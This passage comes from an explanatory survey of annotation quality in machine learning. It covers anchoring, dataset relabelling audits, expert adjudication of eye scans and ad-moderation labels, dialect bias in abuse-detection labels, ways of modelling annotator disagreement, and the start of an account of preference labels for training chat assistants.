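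In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how suggesting a name for an object affects the name annotators choose. They were relabelling four datasets in which annotators draw a box around each object and name it. They normally showed annotators a suggested name, but for a small set of objects they also collected names without one. Showing the suggestion raised the share of annotators who chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen items in the COCO dataset and 4.5 points for animals in COCO, but did not raise it in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Annotators seem to rely on suggestions mainly when the object is hard to identify, which is also when an independent opinion is most useful.

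Northcutt and colleagues compared workers with experts on the same flagged ImageNet images. Workers preferred the classifier's suggestion to the existing label 24.7% of the time, and experts 17.7%. The experts more often rejected both labels. They also spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five, so they had more time to think of a better label.

Showing annotators earlier answers helps with some tasks. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) had some Mechanical Turk workers build on earlier workers' answers and others work alone. Building on earlier answers significantly improved the average quality of written descriptions and brainstormed names. The improvement was not significant for transcribing blurred text, where a poor early guess could mislead later workers. Labelling a photograph is more like transcription,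 because there is usually a right answer and a confident wrong guess can keep later annotators from finding it.

A developer can get most of the benefit of suggestions without the anchoring by asking for an independent label first and revealing the model's answer only if the two differ. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, report a similar approach from an earlier case study. When the answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed from a label that trained annotators had already given, the annotators accepted or incorporated it in about half the cases. They may still have accepted some answers that they could not judge.

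### Recent audits of image datasets

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews earlier attempts to relabel ImageNet, one of which covered 20% of the validation images and another 40%. The paper reports that the corrected labels from these attempts are inconsistent with one another, and that the attempts kept the original, overlapping categories. In the paper's own audit, seven trained annotators are relabelling all 50,000 validation images, drawing a box around each object and revising the definitions of the categories.

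They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images contained objects from several categories, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The 12% error rate is closer to the 9% implied by the earlier expert review than to that review's headline figure of 20%, which included images that needed a second label.

Volkov and colleagues had expected clear guidelines and trained annotators to be enough, but the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The first rule was to label every visible object, which made the labels depend on how hard each person looked for tiny ones. The researchers changed the rule to labelling only objects that a person notices immediately. Annotators are now rechecking finished images against the final rules, because the rules changed during relabelling.

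Conventional classifiers were up to 1.2% more accurate on the new labels, while multimodal language models, which handle both images and text, were 5% to 6% more accurate. One reason the conventional classifiers gained less is probably that they had learned the quirks of the original labels. Anchoring may also explain part of the gap, because the annotators checking the labels could see multimodal models' predictions and may have been swayed by them.

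Missing labels were the main problem in the four datasets that Penquitt and colleagues audited. They found 40% more objects in COCO and 60% more in KITTI, mostly small, crowded or partly hidden ones. Some of the increase comes from different labelling rules, since KITTI's creators had deliberately marked some regions to be ignored. Wrong names were rare, at roughly 1% to 4% in both the old and new labels.

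Penquitt and colleagues say the new labels left model rankings largely unchanged, but their KITTI results are an exception. RT-DETR, a model trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on a standard 100-point measure. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it.

They also tested three automatic methods for finding label errors, which had worked well on artificial mistakes. On the real errors in all four datasets, the methods did worse than a simple list of objects that a detection model had found but the annotators had not, ranked by the model's confidence. The list also had limited success. On COCO, at its best setting, it found 51% of the errors, and 62% of the items it flagged were false alarms.

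## Expert relabelling of eye scans and unsafe advertisements

The trained annotators who relabelled ImageNet had to revise their rules as they went, because written definitions did not settle how to label every image. Doctors who grade eye scans and reviewers who judge advertisements have the same problem. Two teams at Google tried to deal with it by collecting a small number of expert labels. One team used them to supplement a much larger set of cheaper labels, and the other used them to replace such a set.

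### How eye doctors disagreed

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors screen for it by photographing the retina and grading the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The lower grades depend on very small signs. A red dot in the photograph may be a microaneurysm, which is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, or a small haemorrhage, which can change the grade from mild to moderate. In earlier studies, the kappa between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

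Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared voting with adjudication in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade, and the researchers used the adjudicated grades as gold labels. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists also graded the images independently. The results cover the 1,813 images that were clear enough to grade.

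| Grader | Moderate or worse disease detected | Other images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialist | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Vote of three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Single ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Vote of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The six doctors rarely raised false alarms, but each missed between 18% and 26% of the images with moderate or worse disease. The three ophthalmologists' vote detected 83.8% of these images. It would have detected about 85% if their errors had been independent, so voting reduced misses about as much as it could have with three voters. A larger panel might have detected more.

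Voting helped much less when the task was to detect any disease, including mild cases. Individual doctors detected between 70% and 80% of diseased images. From Krause and colleagues' counts, the specialists' vote detected 76% and the ophthalmologists' vote 74%, compared with about 84% if the errors had been independent. The doctors were probably missing many of the same faint microaneurysms.

### What discussion changed

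Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 images, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. Before discussion, the majority had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy and had missed 25 of the 210 cases that were moderate or worse.

The vote and the adjudicated grades still had a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.91. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of grades between the two answers, so calling a mild case healthy counts only a sixteenth as much as calling a proliferative case healthy. The kappa stayed high even though the vote had missed nearly half of the mild cases, because most of the changes were by a single grade.

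A retina specialist also looked for the cause of each of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' vote and the adjudicated grade. Missed microaneurysms caused 36% of them and nearly always made the voted grade too low. Artefacts (marks in the photograph that looked like disease) caused another 20% and usually made the voted grade too high. Confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages caused 16%.

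Artefacts often come from dust or a flaw in the camera lens, so the same mark can mislead doctors on many photographs. In a discussion, one doctor who recognises the mark can point it out to the others, whereas adding votes from doctors who don't recognise it would not correct the error.

Discussion also revealed that the specialists were applying different rules. To identify macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, they looked for fatty deposits near the centre. The study's rule was to count deposits within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some specialists counted those within two. A vote would have mixed the two definitions, whereas after the discussion the specialists reassessed the affected images under the study's rule.

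The standard grading scale also had gaps. For example, an image with many haemorrhages could reasonably be graded moderate or severe. The specialists worked out more precise definitions, and said afterwards that their grading had been more precise than everyday clinical practice. An ordinary doctor who disagrees with the adjudicated grades may therefore be using a looser definition rather than missing something in the photograph.

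Adjudication could not catch a mistake that all three specialists made, because they discussed only the images on which they disagreed. Any such mistake became a gold label. Krause and colleagues also used only one panel, and they suggest comparing different panels in future work. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the consensus reflects these three doctors' way of settling disputes rather than the disease.

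### What the adjudicated images added to the classifier

Krause and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.67 million images with ordinary grades. Many of the grades came from EyePACS, a screening network whose graders gave a single grade to three photographs of an eye. Each photograph received that grade, even if the disease was visible only in one of the others. Ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded some of the images individually.

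The network learned to predict the two kinds of grade as separate outputs, so it could learn what a damaged retina looks like from both without treating an EyePACS grade as equivalent to an ophthalmologist's. Developers can use this simple method to combine labels of different quality when they know where each label came from.

Retina specialists adjudicated a further 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training set. The researchers used these images to choose the network's settings, such as its design, learning rate and image resolution, but did not train the network on them.

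Accurate labels matter for choices such as image resolution. An earlier version of the network used images of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 by 779 pixels, it fills about seven. When the researchers scored the network on detecting any disease, higher resolution improved the area under the ROC curve by only about one point with the specialists' vote as the correct answer, but from 0.952 to 0.984 with the adjudicated grades. The voters had missed many of the faint signs that the sharper images revealed, so scoring against their vote gave little credit for detecting them.

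Scores based on the adjudicated grades also had narrower margins of error, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the network had helped. But scores based on the vote did not always understate improvements, as the results for moderate or worse disease show.

| Network | Scored against specialists' vote | Scored against adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, 299 pixels | 0.952 | 0.942 |
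| Earlier network, 779 pixels | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new system | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Here the gain from higher resolution alone looked larger against the vote, at 0.026 compared with 0.018.

Krause and colleagues conclude that a small set of adjudicated grades allowed substantial improvements in the classifier. Their experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the new system also had more training images, a newer network design and finer output categories, and it combined ten networks. A direct test would have been to choose the settings twice, once with majority-vote labels for the 3,737 images and once with adjudicated labels, and compare the resulting classifiers. They leave training on adjudicated grades to future work.

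The finished system's weighted kappa with the adjudicated grades was 0.84, similar to that of the individual doctors. It missed 6 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease and raised 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists' vote missed 34 and raised 31. The researchers had set a low threshold because a screening program can send doubtful images to a doctor. The network therefore performed about as well as a trained doctor, even though it was trained on ordinary grades and the adjudicated ones were used only to choose its settings.

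### A few hundred expert labels for advertisements

Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post from August 2025, describes an attempt to replace crowd labels altogether. The aim was to detect advertisements that break Google's content rules. The post's example is clickbait, as badmonster, in *Efficient Training Data Reduction Using High-Fidelity Labels and Human Expertise*, quotes it. The procedure is a form of iterative relabelling:

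1. **Label.** A language model receives a written description of clickbait and labels a large pool of advertisements.
2. **Find conflicts.** A program groups similar advertisements, separately for those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign. Where the groups overlap, it picks out similar advertisements with opposite labels.
3. **Ask experts.** Human experts label the selected advertisements.
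4. **Retrain.** The developers fine-tune the model on the expert labels, then repeat the process until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

If the model labels "Doctors hate this trick" as clickbait and "Doctors are surprised by this trick" as benign, either one label is wrong or the boundary between the categories falls between two very similar phrases. In both cases, the model learns more from an expert's labels for these phrases than from another label for an obviously harmless shoe advertisement.

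Google Research tested two small language models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), on an easier and a harder task. For comparison, it fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, around 95% of which were "benign".

In a summary of the post, also titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, the blogger joejoe1313 (2025) writes that the expert versions used only about 250 to 450 labels, collected over five or six rounds. After training on these labels, the larger model's agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher than after training on crowd labels.

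A percentage gain in kappa is a poor guide to how good the final classifier is. A rise from 0.20 to 0.32 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 are both gains of 60%. By the post's rough standards, where values above 0.4 are generally acceptable and those above 0.8 are exceptionally good, the first classifier would still be poor and the second very good.

The "10,000x" in the title is also much larger than the reduction in these experiments, which went from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450, or about 220 to 400 times fewer. joejoe1313 attributes the larger figure to Google's production systems, where it is an upper limit ("up to"). The smaller reduction would still save a lot of money, since 450 expert labels would cost less than half as much as 100,000 crowd labels even if each expert label cost a hundred times as much as a crowd label.

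### Why the gain may not come from expertise

The expert and crowd training sets differed in more than who labelled them. The experts labelled advertisements chosen for being close to the boundary between the categories, and their sets had a different balance of harmful and benign examples. Either difference could have improved the model even if the experts labelled no better than the crowd.

Class balance matters because a small error rate on the common category can make many of the rare category's labels wrong. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 advertisements are harmful, and that crowd workers detect 80% of these and wrongly flag 4% of the benign ones. They produce 4,000 correct "harmful" labels and 3,800 wrong ones. Their labels are 95.2% accurate overall and have a kappa of about 0.60 with the correct answers, well above the post's threshold for acceptable agreement. Yet almost half of the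 advertisements that the model is trained to treat as harmful are benign.

If those errors were random, 100,000 labels could still train a good classifier, but not if workers consistently misread part of the policy. An expert-labelled set with more harmful examples would avoid some of this damage, but a crowd-labelled set with a better balance of harmful and harmless examples might too.

Google Research would need two more training sets to separate the possible causes of the gain. One would use crowd labels for the advertisements the experts saw, to show how much of the gain came from choosing the right items. The other would use expert labels for an equally small random sample, to show how much came from the experts.

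Earlier experiments suggest that both contribute. Umansky and colleagues found that only trained assistants' labels reliably improved their model, and Chen and colleagues got better results from relabelling doubtful items than random ones. However, a Hacker News commenter discussing the Google post reported that, in their own comparison of selection methods for text classification, choosing items at random worked better once the experimental settings were equal. This is an anecdote, but it is a reason to include a random sample in any such test.

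The models were scored on their agreement with experts, which also favoured the expert-trained ones. That is reasonable if the experts' reading of the policy is correct by definition, but part of the gain could come from learning the experts' particular habits, as in the 2008 emotion experiment.

The small expert sets could work only because the models had already learned language during pretraining. A few hundred advertisements can teach a pretrained model which ones a particular company considers unsafe.

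### Offensive advertisements in search results

Another Google team, working on search advertisements, also found that label quality limited its classifier, but ended up using far more labels. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect advertisements that are offensive only when shown for particular searches. A "Night Out Dress", for example, is an ordinary product but an inappropriate result for someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

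The team gave its annotators detailed guidelines and combined their labels by majority vote. It regularly tested annotators on unambiguous gold items and kept only the labels of those who scored well. Experts then reviewed labels that were probably wrong, such as "offensive" labels on advertisements that an early model had classified as harmless with high confidence.

Despite these precautions, annotators still disagreed about borderline cases and found it hard to concentrate when almost everything they saw was harmless. The gold items may have contributed to the problem, because unambiguous items test whether annotators are paying attention but reveal little about how they interpret the rules in difficult cases. Repeating the few offensive examples during training also repeated their label errors, and deeper networks often became more confident in wrong predictions. Kumar and colleagues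 concluded that the human labels were limiting the classifier, though they give no figures for these failed attempts.

The researchers then linked advertisements with similar images and landing pages to find more offensive examples. A program followed these links from known offensive advertisements to others that were likely to be offensive, and used those to select borderline pairs of searches and advertisements. People labelled several thousand of these pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a large Gemini model on the human labels, had it label billions of other examples, and trained a smaller, faster classifier on those examples.

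In a live test, the new classifier reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% relative to the old one, at the same false positive rate. Kumar and colleagues don't report separate results for the borderline examples, the machine labels and the new classifier's design, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

Another Gemini model judged the live test. The researchers had compared its labels with those of subject experts on difficult cases, and asked a panel of policy experts to settle the disagreements. The panel agreed with the model more often than with the individual experts. Like the eye study, this check missed cases where the model and the expert made the same mistake, because the panel reviewed only disagreements. Kumar and colleagues gave the judging model a different design from the model that produced the training labels to make shared errors less likely,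 but both were Gemini models and could have learned some of the same errors.

Applying one decision to many items saves even more labour, but it also spreads mistakes. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar advertisements, has a language model review one from each group, and applies its decision to the rest. If the reviewed advertisement is harmless but another in its group contains an offensive word, the other is wrongly labelled harmless. A wrong decision about the reviewed advertisement can mislabel the whole group, and a classifier learns this kind of clustered error most easily.

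### Where expert labels are most useful

In all these cases, annotators had to interpret written rules, and even experts sometimes interpreted them differently. Snow and colleagues' workers could use ordinary knowledge to decide which of two events came first, but ordinary knowledge does not tell anyone how many haemorrhages make an eye disease severe, or which phrases a company counts as clickbait. Someone has to decide, and experts can discuss the decision and turn it into a rule that other annotators can follow.

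Positives were also rare. Only 12% of the gradable eye images showed moderate or worse disease, about 5% of the crowd's advertising labels were positive, and Kumar and colleagues' classifier blocks roughly one advertisement in 10,000. A developer who sends experts a random sample of such data will mostly pay them to label obvious negatives.

The difficult decisions are mostly about cases near the boundary between categories. Discussion changed the grades of 113 eye images, 86 of them by only one step. A few experts can review many of these borderline cases if they use a model or disagreements between cheaper annotators to find them.

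Experts' labels can be more useful for choosing and testing classifiers than for training them. A few thousand expert labels are a tiny part of a large training set, but they can determine which classifier the developer uses. Krause and colleagues used their adjudicated images this way. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar practice at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, which uses a small reference set curated by experts as a stable benchmark for other sources of moderation decisions. Such a set needs regular additions because new kinds of harmful content keep appearing.

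Developers should also have experts label a randomly chosen sample of items, including ones on which every annotator and the model agreed, because checking only disputed items can never reveal a mistake that they all make. Most of these checks will find no error. If 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong, checking 300 of them will find about three errors. But a few errors of the same kind would be a reason to look for more.

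## Abusive-comment labels and the biases annotators share

The eye doctors and advertising reviewers could settle many disputes by making a written rule more precise, but whether a comment is abusive depends more on the reader. Crowd labels can still train a useful abuse detector. Sometimes, though, most of the annotators misread a comment in the same way, and collecting more votes then reinforces the wrong label.

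### A detector of personal attacks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, but the 63 million comments people wrote on its English discussion pages between 2004 and 2015 are far too many to label by hand. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label 115,737 of them and trained a classifier to score the rest.

Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks. The researchers therefore took about two thirds of their sample from comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those comments were attacks. At least ten workers judged each comment, and 4,053 people produced roughly 1.2 million labels in total. The workers disagreed often. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa but suited to large groups who label different items, was 0.45.

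The classifier's inputs were short runs of letters, which helps with misspelt insults. It worked best when trained on soft labels, meaning the share of workers who judged a comment to be an attack. Using these instead of the majority's answer raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.959 to 0.966, even though the classifier was tested on predicting the majority's answer.

To compare the classifier with people, Wulczyn and colleagues collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments. They used ten of each comment's labels as the correct answer and between one and ten of the others as a prediction.

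| Who predicts | Area under the ROC curve | Correlation with the share who saw an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0.885 | 0.54 |
| Three workers | 0.955 | 0.65 |
| Five workers | 0.971 | 0.68 |
| Ten workers | 0.985 | 0.71 |
| Classifier | 0.972 | 0.66 |

The classifier beat three workers on both measures, so Wulczyn and colleagues describe it as equal to a group of three. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because three workers who each answer yes or no can produce only four different scores, while the classifier can rank comments much more finely.

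The classifier was less reliable on individual comments. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, it missed 37% of attacks, and 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks. That is too inaccurate for punishing people automatically but good enough for counting attacks, and the researchers used it to estimate that fewer than a fifth of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week.

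The test's correct answers also came from the same pool of workers as the training labels, so the test could not detect mistakes that the whole pool made. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about their workers, whose idea of an attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's community.

### False alarms about a dialect

African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied the dialect in two widely used sets of crowd-labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, trained a classifier on each set, and counted how often it flagged tweets the crowd workers had not flagged.

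With the first set, the classifier called 46.3% of such tweets in African American English "offensive", compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. With the second set, it called 26.0% of those in African American English "abusive", compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of white users.

Overall accuracy hid the first classifier's errors on harmless tweets in African American English. It classified 94.3% of all tweets in the dialect correctly, compared with only 87.5% of the others. Workers had labelled most of the dialect tweets in that set offensive, so there were few harmless ones to misclassify.

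The workers had labelled these falsely flagged tweets harmless, so the classifier was harsher on the dialect than the workers were. The true rates are probably higher, because the calculation leaves out harmless tweets that the workers had also wrongly flagged.

A classifier can amplify a bias in its training labels because it usually picks the more likely label. If workers label 60% of tweets containing a dialect word as offensive, the classifier may flag every tweet containing that word.

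The choice of tweets can make this worse. The first dataset's creators searched Twitter for terms from a list of hate speech, and some of those terms have friendly uses in the dialect. The dataset therefore probably has too few examples of ordinary conversation. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that classifiers may learn to associate the dialect with abuse even if every label is correct.

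Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five datasets, including these two. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with either Black or white Americans.

| Who labelled the training data | Label predicted | Black-associated language | White-associated language |
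|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowd workers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Researchers (2016) | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists (2016) | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Replacing crowd workers with researchers or activists did not remove the gap. But all five datasets included tweets found by keyword search, so the gap could come from the choice of tweets as well as from the labels. The test tweets were also unlabelled, so part of the gap could be a real difference in what people wrote. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

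Perspective, a scoring service from the Google unit where Thain and Dixon worked, had similar faults. In the dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the standard version 6%. Automatic scores have misjudged other groups too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

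### Telling workers the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators were part of the cause. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers, with five workers per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race.

Workers who weren't prompted about dialect or race rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they thought about the author's race. Workers were less likely to be offended themselves only when they considered race.

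The tweets were the same in each case, so how they were collected cannot explain the change. However, some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know, but without gold labels it cannot show how many of the original labels were wrong.

About 75% of the workers who took part were white. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who do not speak the dialect are overrepresented on Mechanical Turk generally, so several annotators are likely to misread the same tweet.

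### Why more votes do not remove a shared bias

Each tweet in the second dataset had labels from five workers, and the bias was still there. A little algebra shows why. Treat each annotator's rating as the correct value plus an error. Suppose that the errors have variance s² and that any two annotators' errors have correlation r. The sum of n errors has n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

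s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

This equals s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. The individual part of the error shrinks as the developer adds annotators, while the shared part, r, stays the same.

| Annotators | Variance left, r = 0 | Variance left, r = 0.2 | Variance left, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 50.5% |
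| No limit | 0% | 20% | 50% |

At r = 0.2, ten annotators are worth fewer than four independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five.

A developer cannot find r by measuring agreement, because two annotators also agree when both recognise real abuse. To separate shared mistakes from correct answers, the developer needs outside information, such as labels from people who speak the dialect.

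Reducing the error that annotators share requires changing what they know, as telling workers the dialect did, or changing who the annotators are. Recruiting people who make different mistakes reduces the shared error by lowering r.

### Annotators' beliefs

It is not obvious which annotators to recruit. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, such as denial of racial inequality.

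These beliefs strongly predicted ratings of the five posts that were prejudiced against Black people. The higher annotators scored on the scale, the less racist they found the posts, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. More conservative annotators also found the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. Annotators who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

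The results were much weaker for the five posts in African American English. People with more racist beliefs tended to rate them as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No belief or identity predicted how offensive people found the posts.

A second study resembled ordinary dataset labelling, with 173 annotators rating 571 posts and six people rating each post. Conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Black and white annotators' ratings of posts in the dialect did not differ significantly in either study. The researchers had expected a difference, and its absence suggests that recruiting annotators by race alone might not correct the labels. But the first study had only five posts in the dialect, and only about 35 of the annotators in the second were Black.

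The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings from the second study. For posts prejudiced against Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this comparison a pilot.

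### Mistake or disagreement

An annotator who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult has misunderstood it, and should change the label after learning what it means. But two annotators can both understand a post demanding a "white pride day" and still disagree about whether it is racist. More information about the post would probably not settle that, because they disagree about what racism is.

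Chew and colleagues also distinguish, in their model of labelling error, between tasks where every item has one correct answer and tasks where each annotator can have a different valid one. They offer a statistical check of which description fits a dataset better. Before collecting labels, the developer still has to decide whose view of racism the classifier should apply, because no statistical check can determine that.

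### Strict or open instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that developers should explicitly choose between two kinds of instructions. Under strict instructions, annotators apply a written rule whatever they think of it, which suits a company enforcing its own policy. Under open instructions, they give their personal opinions, which suits a researcher studying how opinions differ. Many datasets were collected without a clear choice between the two, so their labels reflect a mix of annotators' opinions and a vague rule.

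They tested the difference on 200 tweets with three groups of 20 annotators. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it meets the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

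Asking about criteria made no difference by itself. Annotators given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, and the detailed guidelines produced the agreement.

Good guidelines take a lot of work to write and use. Whoever writes them has to know the subject and anticipate difficult cases, and annotators need training and time to look things up. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Even guidelines that detailed will not cover some cases.

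High agreement also doesn't mean the rule is right, because careful annotators will follow a guideline that wrongly treats a friendly dialect word as a slur. A written rule at least lets outsiders see the mistake and object to it. Even a good rule may not prevent bias. The crowd workers who labelled the first of Sap's two datasets had instructions to judge the whole tweet and its context, not particular words, but a classifier trained on their labels still penalised the dialect.

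When labels made under strict instructions turn out to be wrong, the developer needs to know whether the rule or the annotator was at fault. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied, and names only one earlier labelling method that requires them to, which was for antisemitism. Recording the guideline adds work to every label, but it would show which rules cause the most trouble.

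### Keeping every annotator's label

Developers who want a range of opinions can keep each annotator's labels separate. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with a shared core and a separate output to predict each annotator's labels. The model can combine these predictions by vote.

They tested a model with a separate output for each annotator on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model reached an F1 of 59.5 at predicting the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on those labels. It took 22.3 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 minutes for the majority-label model. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, took 158 minutes to train and reached only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

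Majority labels can be inconsistent when different annotators label different posts. If two posts contain the same phrase but one goes to stricter annotators, their majority labels may differ. Each annotator's own labels are probably more consistent, which may be why learning them separately helped.

The method needs many labels from each annotator. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it did better than the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although most of these differences were within the variation between training runs.

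Splits in the predicted votes also matched real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, so a moderator could use them to choose which comments to review. But they won't reveal a mistake that every annotator makes, such as misreading a dialect, because the model will learn to predict that mistake for all of them.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of labels needed from each person. Their *Beyond Majority Voting* is a different paper from the earlier one of that name about combining language models' answers. They group annotators who tend to agree, then train one output per group. Across 13 hate-speech datasets, mostly in African languages, this method scored 73.9 on average, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

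On Zulu, the majority-label model scored 21.0 and the grouped version scored 89.7. The first score is about what a model would get by giving every post the same label, so the majority-label model had evidently failed to learn the task. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the value of keeping annotators separate.

Learning individual annotators' judgements can be a mistake when a task has right answers. Davani and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues (2019), who found that on more objective tasks, such as common-sense questions, models trained on particular people's judgements did not generalise well to new people's. Such a model has partly learned the annotators instead of the task. A developer can check for this by testing on labels from people who supplied none of the training labels, but this will miss any bias the two groups share.

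### Choosing whose judgement counts

A vote among predicted opinions still lets the largest group of annotators outvote everyone else. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed jury learning, in which the developer specifies the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how that jury would judge each comment. A forum for Black users could, for example, specify a mostly Black jury.

This makes the choice of judges explicit, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the judges are whoever accepted the work. But it requires a lot of personal information. According to Belay and colleagues, the method needs each annotator's gender, race, education, politics, age, parental status and religiosity. These characteristics may still not predict the judgements that matter. Race did not predict ratings of African American English in Sap and colleagues' 2021 studies, so changing the racial make-up of a jury might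 have little effect on how those comments are labelled.

The jury's predicted verdict also depends on having enough real labels from people like its members. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample of opinion requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Models that share information between similar annotators can work with fewer labels from each, but this relies on the assumption that people with the same characteristics tend to judge alike.

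## Human preference labels for training chat assistants

A request such as "write a polite email to my landlord" has many acceptable answers, so annotators judging a chat assistant cannot pick the right one from a short list of categories. Developers instead show them two answers to the same request and ask which is better. This choice is called a preference label. Like a judgement about whether a comment is abusive, it depends partly on who makes it.

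People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could not have written either. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, expect this to matter most for tasks where a good example takes great skill or a lot of time to produce. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one person's 5 out of 7 may be another person's 6.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

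Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used preference labels to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. **Write examples.** Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. **Rank answers.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from the fine-tuned model.
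3. **Train a reward model.** A second model learned from these rankings to give each answer a score.
4. **Train the assistant.** The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely.

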